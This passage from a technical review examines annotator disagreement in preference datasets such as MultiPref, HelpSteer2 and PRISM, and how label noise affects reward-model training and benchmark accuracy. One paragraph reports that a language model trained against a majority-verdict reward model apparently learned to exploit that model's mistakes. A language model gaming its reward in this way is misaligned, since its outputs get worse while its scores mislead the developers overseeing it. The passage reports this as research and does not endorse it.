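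Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better statistical models could account for the noise, for example by giving each annotator a separate error rate. They answer that a team should treat the categories differently, discarding answers that reflect no preference, keeping real minority views and fixing confusing questions. This is persuasive if researchers can tell the categories apart, but the 44 cases don't establish that they can.

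Ghafouri and colleagues also answer the objection that errors average out in large datasets, arguing that systematic errors don't. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model. They accept that the problem's overall scale is unknown, and that human preferences may matter less as developers find other ways to train models.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for many inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks and vary with the type of content. However, an annotator can pass an attention check and still skim a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues' own example, in which somebody gave 91 to a reply that only repeated the prompt, looks very much like inattention.

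Having annotators judge some items twice adds little to a project's cost. In a project with 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. If five annotators shared the work equally, each would repeat 100 items, enough to estimate a self-agreement rate of 75% with a standard error of about four percentage points.

### Ten causes of diverging preferences

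Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, reach a different conclusion based on disagreements between people. They studied individual judgements from two datasets, including ones that the published versions had combined or removed. MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators. The restored HelpSteer2 data contain about 12,000 pairs, with preferences based on separate ratings of each response.

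With all annotations restored, weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure is lower than the 0.465 for its unfiltered helpfulness ratings because it measures agreement on the difference between two ratings, and that difference contains the errors in both.

Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Annotators reported significant preferences for opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

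Researchers on the team developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently. The published frequencies are:

| Cause | What the annotators may disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reasonable reading of the request to follow | 20% | 22% |
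| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether safety concerns justify a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
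| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a false or broken output matters | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so each column adds up to about 160%. The most common cause is verbosity. In one example, which asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Annotators as a group may lean towards longer responses, but individuals differ in how much they want to read.

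Annotators disagreed for a different reason when a request was underspecified. The model was asked to pretend to be a database server. In one response it described itself as reliable and fast, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. In neither response had the model clearly misread the request.

Kappa for the three coders' labels was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, when two sets of causes counted as a match only if they were identical. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is respectable for a difficult task, and much better than that between the two readers who tried to label items as ambiguous or subjective.

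Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator error. But their coders had to infer causes from the texts. If one response is much longer, a coder would naturally label the disagreement "verbosity", whether or not length influenced anyone's choice. Also coding the pairs on which annotators agreed would show whether differences in length and format are more common when people disagree.

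The 39% of pairs on which MultiPref's annotators diverged could reflect mistakes as well as differences in taste. Four annotators who each made independent mistakes on 12% of pairs would split on 40% of them, even if one response in every pair were clearly better. This comparison is rough because MultiPref includes ties and the 39% figure excludes slight preferences.

### Reward models on contested pairs

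A reward model ought to score two responses closer together when annotators disagree about which is better, whatever the reason, than when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, using either the majority's verdict or every annotator's answer, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs.

The models scored contested pairs about as decisively as agreed ones, even when trained on every answer, though some difference remained. A model trained to predict average HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 for contested pairs, about halfway between the two, and 1.34 for strongly contested ones.

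A second test measured how well a small gap in scores identified strongly contested pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, no better than chance. This is probably because similar responses get similar scores, whereas the responses in strongly contested pairs often look very different.

AI judges behaved in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to compare responses and counted how often it picked a winner instead of a tie:

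| Annotators' verdict | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly contested | 76.0% | 65.0% |

This can put a model with a deliberate policy at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model to find 50 prompts likely to divide people in WildBench, a test scored by AI judges. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six cases, a model asked for clarification of an unclear request, and it lost five times. A developer may have good reasons to prefer a refusal or a question in such cases.

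To detect disagreement, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict an average score and a spread for each response, instead of a single number. The model compares the gap between two responses' averages with their spreads, so a pair can have different averages and still count as contested. On MultiPref, this raised the detection score for contested pairs from 0.458 to 0.615. The model picked the annotators' preferred response 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the standard version. On HelpSteer2, the detection score rose from 0.482 to 0.582, again with almost no change in accuracy. The model still missed much of the disagreement on both datasets.

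### Taste or no settled preference?

Zhang and colleagues compared judgements from different people and found reasons why they might reasonably differ. This method is poorly suited to detecting whether a person's own judgements are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues examined that by comparing repeated judgements from the same people, and found that some changed. Their method is poorly suited to detecting reasonable grounds for disagreement between people.

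Unless annotators judge the same pair of answers more than once, sorting their disagreements into the ten causes can't show whether someone consistently prefers short answers or was only reacting to length that time. The same person might choose the short answer on Monday because it is direct and the long one on Friday because it is thorough, and coders could label both choices "verbosity".

Comparing people only with themselves has the opposite limitation. If Ana always prefers short answers and Ben always prefers long ones, both pass a consistency test, and the test doesn't reveal that they disagree. An annotator who consistently misreads the instructions also passes. The 44 PRISM cases exclude every consistent rating, so none of them could have reflected a stable taste.

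Other studies partly support each side. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one statement follows from another. Kappas between them ranged from 0.31 to 0.41, but the annotators had recognizable habits. One chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. A habit that persists across hundreds of items is not random noise, although the annotators may have interpreted the labels differently rather than the sentences.

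In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues built a dataset using a two-round procedure designed to separate mistakes from valid differences. Annotators explained each label in their own words, which can expose a mistake they would otherwise repeat unnoticed.

In many disagreements between judges, one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, people gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time, so most disagreements were of this kind. That pattern suggests weak preferences, or different thresholds for calling a tie, more than conflicting tastes.

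Strong opposing preferences are the best evidence for taste, and they occur in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Yet in the memory study, people failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences after three days. On present evidence, each explanation probably accounts for a substantial share of disagreements, but nobody can say how large each share is for preference data. The 23% stable share from the two-week study is a reason not to assume that disagreement is mostly taste, although that study used different tasks and unusually contentious items.

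Asking the same annotators to judge MultiPref's contested pairs again could settle much of this by showing whether they make the same choices. If twenty annotators each repeated 25 pairs, the resulting 500 comparisons would be enough to measure self-agreement to within about four percentage points, before allowing for differences between annotators.

### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice can make people look more divided than they are. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends the word "variation" instead of "disagreement", partly because "disagreement" suggests that only one view can be right. Variation can come from an ambiguous item, an uncertain annotator, a real difference of opinion or several options being correct.

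Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tested the last possibility in Malaysia. They illustrate it with the question of when the country became independent. The answer could be 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. An annotator might accept both, but a forced choice would record only one.

In one study, 20 Malaysians from several ethnic backgrounds judged AI responses to 107 prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the three responses to each prompt, marking each one acceptable or not and giving a reason. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority, so picking a single winner would discard at least one acceptable response.

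The observed 79% can be explained by how readily participants accepted responses, so it isn't evidence of the hidden consensus that Chua and colleagues infer from it. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If three people accepted responses at random at that rate, a majority would accept any given response 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses accepted by a majority. The figure would therefore be close to 79% even if participants didn't agree at all about which responses were acceptable.

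Individual participants' judgements are better evidence for the paper's main argument. In 225 of 321 cases (70%), a participant accepted more than one response to the same prompt. Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice can make it look as if there is a single best answer, because it always produces a winner. They rightly describe their small study as a demonstration, not an estimate of how common the problem is in Malaysia.

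An annotator can find two summaries acceptable and still choose the shorter one every time. To separate these judgements, a team could ask annotators which output is better and whether each one is acceptable. The answers would change how to read the four-to-three vote on the wedding-dress summaries. If all seven annotators found both summaries acceptable, either would be good enough. But if the three in the minority rejected the winning summary because it misstates the post, the narrow majority would be a poor reason to reward it.

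## What low agreement does to trained reward models

Developers can tolerate a lot of disagreement among annotators if the reward model still learns what most people prefer. Some of the apparent harm from disagreement comes from errors in the test labels.

### Why a perfect reward model can score only 80%

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs that they kept out of its training data. Suppose these test labels are right 80% of the time, which is one explanation for a kappa of 0.36. A reward model that always identified the better output would then score only 80%. The general formula, where m is how often the model is right and q is how often the labels are right, is:

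measured accuracy = m × q + (1 − m) × (1 − q)

If 80% of test labels are correct and label errors are independent of the model's errors, a model that is right on 90% of pairs scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. This label noise shrinks a ten-point difference in accuracy between two models to six points. A model that scores 70% on such labels is right on about 83% of pairs.

The ceiling is lower if the disagreement comes from unclear pairs. At the same kappa of 0.36, a perfect model matches the labels on the 36% of pairs with a clear winner and on half of the rest, so it scores 68%. If tastes are divided 80/20 on every pair, always predicting the more popular output scores 80%. For balanced choices by annotators from a common pool, the ceiling always lies between two values:

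(1 + kappa) / 2 and (1 + √kappa) / 2

The Reddit annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, so the best possible reward model would score between 72% and 83%, where the lower value is the raw agreement rate. A model that matches annotators more often than they match each other is therefore not suspicious, because it can learn to predict the usual choice, while a comparison between two annotators includes the errors of both.

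Collecting several labels per test pair raises the highest score a reward model can reach if the labeling errors are random. With a majority vote of three labels, the perfect model scores 90% and the model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%.

### What random errors cost in training

Random errors in training labels weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose error-free labels would favor answers with a worked example 55% of the time. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, those answers win 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53% of the labels, which is three points above 50% instead of five.

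A smaller lead takes more data to detect. For the lead to be twice its standard error, a team needs about 400 error-free labels or 1,100 noisy ones, which is 2.8 times as many. For close comparisons like this one, the multiplier is 1/kappa:

| Random error rate | Kappa between annotators | Labels needed per error-free label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
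| 40% | 0.04 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100 |

When people's preferences are more lopsided, the multiplier is larger, but a team needs few labels in either case.

By the same arithmetic, labeling more pairs is better than labeling each pair more often. A majority vote of three annotators is right 90% of the time, which makes it worth about 1.7 single labels, but it takes three labels to produce. A team with plenty of unlabeled pairs would learn more by giving each annotator a different pair, as the Reddit project mostly did.

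All of this fails if the errors consistently favor one kind of answer. Suppose annotators would prefer the shorter answer 55% of the time if they judged carefully, but they hurry on a random fifth of the pairs and pick the longer answer. Shorter answers then win only 0.8 × 0.55 = 44% of the labels. Just 11% of the labels are wrong, about half as many as in the random case, yet the labels now favor longer answers. Collecting more labels would only make the reward model learn this wrong preference more reliably. If all annotators hurry on the same pairs, these errors even raise kappa.

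### Dropping annotators who disagree

Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate, and that leaving out annotators with low agreement did not help. This is not very surprising, because even a mediocre annotator's labels contain information.

Suppose most annotators are right 80% of the time, which is 30 points better than chance. If errors are random, adding a few labels from a weaker annotator helps as long as that person beats chance by more than half as much, or is right more than 65% of the time. Someone at that limit would agree with the others on 59% of pairs, while the others would agree among themselves on 68%, so an annotator with clearly lower agreement can still be worth keeping.

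The project's paid trial and later dismissals had already removed many of the worst annotators, and the researchers gave the rest detailed instructions, regular feedback and answers to their questions in a shared chat room. Further filtering brought no benefit in this workforce, but that doesn't mean a team could safely skip the trial. An open crowdsourcing site may well have annotators who are below the limit or who don't read the texts at all.

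### HelpSteer2's benchmark comparison

Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in the HelpSteer2 paper, which calls agreement "crucial for model training". They base this on "initial explorations" and don't report the results. The dataset itself did produce a strong reward model. The researchers trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on four datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model should score a chosen response above a rejected one:

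| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 66.5% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 66.7% |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 67.7% |

The overall score excludes Prior Sets, an optional category built from older preference datasets.

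The closest comparison is between HelpSteer2 and the original HelpSteer, because both contain ratings of the same five qualities. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, and HelpSteer2 had at least three. But the prompts also changed, from business tasks averaging about 2,500 characters to chatbot users' requests averaging about 700. HelpSteer's responses all came from one model, while HelpSteer2's came from several generations of models and some human writers. The new responses were also three times as long. Any of these changes could explain much of the 22.7-point gain. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning, which the new prompts and responses may have covered more.

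The other two datasets differ from HelpSteer2 in even more ways. Anthropic's is about ten times larger, and the researchers trained on it for one pass instead of two. They also credit part of HelpSteer2's success to training on detailed ratings instead of choices, which is unrelated to agreement.

The model trained on HelpSteer2 had no advantage in ordinary chat and came last on Prior Sets, though only 2.3 points separate the four models there. Noisy test labels may have narrowed those gaps, and the model trained on Anthropic's data may have benefited from test material similar to its training data.

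Researchers could isolate the effect of agreement by training the same base model separately on HelpSteer2's unfiltered ratings, its filtered ratings, and a random subset of the unfiltered ratings the same size as the filtered set. Chen, Dodda and Yang compared trained and untrained annotators on the same dialogues, but they reported no agreement figure for the untrained group.

### Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

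Researchers can control the error rate by corrupting labels themselves. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports such an experiment on two tasks, with three types of noise. It measures performance by win rate, the share of comparisons that the trained model's outputs win:

- Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points.
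- Above 40%, ten more points of noise could lower it by 20 to 30 points.
- At 45% noise, the win rate was still above one half on both tasks.
- At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it fell below one half, so training did harm.

This pattern fits how the number of labels needed grows with noise. Going from 10% to 20% noise less than doubles that number, which a large dataset can make up for, but going from 40% to 45% quadruples it. If random errors explain a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4, the error rate is 18–23%, well inside the range where losses were modest.

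The three types of noise did similar harm at the same rate, and the paper concludes that the rate matters more than the type. That conclusion is too broad if it covers errors caused by habits that annotators share. In the example of the hurried annotators, 11% wrong labels did more damage than 20% would have done if the errors were random.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a similar test on HelpSteer2, whose preference labels run from −3 to 3. They replaced a share of the training labels with random ones and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the result. They tested it on RewardBench and on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. The second column below is calculated from the procedure, for pairs whose original label favored one response:

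| Labels replaced | Labels now favoring the other response | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Even in the last row, 43% of labels favor the original side by chance and the rest are ties, so the model learns nothing useful.

The 50% row is the nearest match to a kappa of 0.36, and in that row scores fell by 8.6 points on one benchmark and 2.5 on the other. HelpSteer2 has only about 8,700 training pairs. Replacing half the labels halves every lead, so the corrupted set holds roughly as much information about close comparisons as 2,200 clean pairs. A larger dataset should lose less accuracy. With half the labels replaced, accuracy also fell more where the responses were harder to tell apart, by 9.2 points on RewardBench's hard chat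 pairs compared with 4.7 on its ordinary ones.

In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one step up or down the scale, choosing the direction at random. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when they moved every label. They call these shifts systematic noise and conclude that their method absorbs systematic biases, but the errors had no consistent direction. One step also never turns a preference for one response into a preference for the other, since a 1 becomes either 0 or 2. The test therefore shows that random errors in the strength of a preference do little harm, which is useful because annotators often disagree about strength.

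The experiment could have tested a bias shared by annotators by moving every label one step towards the longer response. The method learns where the boundaries between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" lie, but it uses the same boundaries for every pair, so it couldn't correct for length.

The small differences in these results are unreliable. Accuracy was 80.8% with three quarters of the labels shifted and 84.6% with all of them shifted, even though more noise shouldn't improve accuracy. Accuracy may therefore vary by about four points between training runs by chance, which is as much as it fell when 25% of labels were replaced at random.

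### Training on agreement as a measure of strength

If four annotators all choose the same response, the difference in quality between the two responses is probably larger than if they split three to one. Ordinary training loses this information when it uses a single choice per pair. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to train a reward model to distinguish larger differences from smaller ones.

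One study trained a reward model on MultiPref, which has four judgements per pair of responses, but gave the model only one randomly chosen verdict for each pair. It used all four judgements to calculate an agreement score, in which a clear preference counts twice as much as a slight one. It then ranked the pairs by this score in small groups, usually of four or five. The model had to predict the verdict for each pair and separate the two responses' rewards more widely in pairs with higher agreement. Because only the order within a group matters, nobody has to decide how much wider the gap should be.

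For comparison, the researchers sorted the pairs by other measures of strength. They tested each version on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and averaged 30 runs:

| What determined the order of the pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| No order (standard training) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2% |
| Annotator's response time | 47.2% |
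| Random order | 47.7% |

Agreement improved accuracy by 3.0 points. The gain from stated strength was not statistically significant, and response time did no better than a random order. MultiPref's annotators also had to write justifications and answer other questions, so their response times may be a poor measure of how hard the choice was.

The agreement version matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs, but it needed 2.8 times as many judgements in total because each pair needed four instead of one. Kaufmann and colleagues present it as a proof of concept for what a clean measure of preference strength can do.

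The model's improvement seems to have come more from how it used the agreement than from the extra labels. When the researchers trained an ordinary model on the average opinion of all four annotators, it scored 0.4 points below standard training, a difference well within chance. Using agreement as a target probability for the chosen response gained only 0.5 points, also within chance. By the label-cost arithmetic, an ordinary model should have learned more from four judgements per pair than from one. It showed no clear gain, so random label errors may not have been what limited accuracy on this benchmark.

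Stated strength appears more useful in the work of Afsharrad and colleagues. They compared reward models trained on HelpSteer2. A standard model that ignored strength made 433 errors on RewardBench, and their version that used it made 282. HelpSteer2's strength labels combine several people's ratings, while Kaufmann and colleagues used one person's choice between "slight" and "clear". A combined rating partly measures agreement, since it can be extreme only if nearly everybody reports a strong preference. That may explain why strength helped in one study and not in the other, although the datasets and training methods also differ.

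### Predicting the spread of opinion

Another approach is to have the reward model predict how much opinions of a response vary, as Zhang and colleagues did to detect contested pairs. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a mathematical problem with this. With r for a response's average score and s for its spread, the probability that somebody prefers response 1 is:

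Φ((r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

The probability that the response with the higher average score is preferred is 76% if the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, and also if the averages differ by 2 and both spreads are 2. Preference pairs alone can't distinguish these cases, so the predicted spreads have no fixed scale.

Fang and colleagues therefore added two coarse labels for each response, showing whether its quality was above a low threshold and above a high one. These came from an existing reward model called Skywork or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on several datasets and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

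| Training method | MultiPref | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for each response | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Majority verdict | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Average and spread | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Average and spread, with quality labels | 78.4–82.1% | 79.9–83.8% |

On MultiPref, the full method beat the majority-verdict model by 2.5 to 6.2 points. Much of that gain could come from the outside models, which add their own information about what makes a good response. The ordinary models in this comparison didn't receive the quality labels, so it's unclear how much predicting the spread contributed. Without those labels, the model that predicts the spread scored below the majority-verdict model on MultiPref and below the vote-share model on HelpSteer3.

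The first two rows use the same pairs and the same annotators, so they show directly how keeping disagreement in the data affects accuracy. The effect was inconsistent. Replacing vote shares with a majority verdict raised accuracy by 4.2 points on MultiPref but lowered it by 1.7 on HelpSteer3. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the MultiPref result reversed, with accuracy of 59.3% for vote shares and 57.1% for majority verdicts.

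Fang and colleagues also used the MultiPref reward models to train a language model, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. With the majority-verdict model, the answers soon got worse, apparently because the language model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Quality declined less with the vote-share model, despite that model's lower RewardBench score. Majority verdicts had produced wider score gaps, and overconfident scores may be easier to exploit. No people judged these answers, but the result suggests that benchmark accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing how to handle disagreement.

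### Does stated strength predict another person's choice?

If strong preferences are more likely to be shared, a team could use one annotator's stated strength instead of paying for a second opinion. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for this pattern in HelpSteer3. They set aside one annotator's rating of each pair and kept the case only if the remaining annotators all favored the same response. They then checked whether the held-out annotator favored it too:

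| Average strength among the others (1 to 3) | Held-out ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 points higher for the strongest preferences than for the weakest, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 4.3. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger judgements predict more reproducible choices, but caution that this holds only when the remaining annotators agree.

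The filter applied to the published data can explain the whole difference. As in HelpSteer2-Preference, Nvidia kept three ratings per pair, and it excluded pairs with ratings more than two points apart. Two annotators could therefore favor different responses only if their ratings were −1 and 1. If either of the other two annotators reported more than a slight preference, the pair would have been excluded if the held-out annotator favored the other response. Agreement in the lower two rows had to be 100%, regardless of the raw ratings.

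The counts fit this explanation. An agreement rate of 96.35% on 3,236 ratings means 118 disagreements, all in the top row. With three ratings per pair, 118 pairs that split two to one would also produce exactly the 7,165 held-out ratings in the table.

The paper also trains language models, and its best version won 65–68% of comparisons against a standard method, with a reward model as judge. That version uses stated preference strength but also adjusts for response length and differences between prompts, so the result doesn't show how much preference strength contributed.

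Strong preferences may still be easier to reproduce, and the small three-day repeat gave slight evidence of this. Khorasani and colleagues' test would work on unfiltered ratings, where two annotators can strongly prefer opposite responses.
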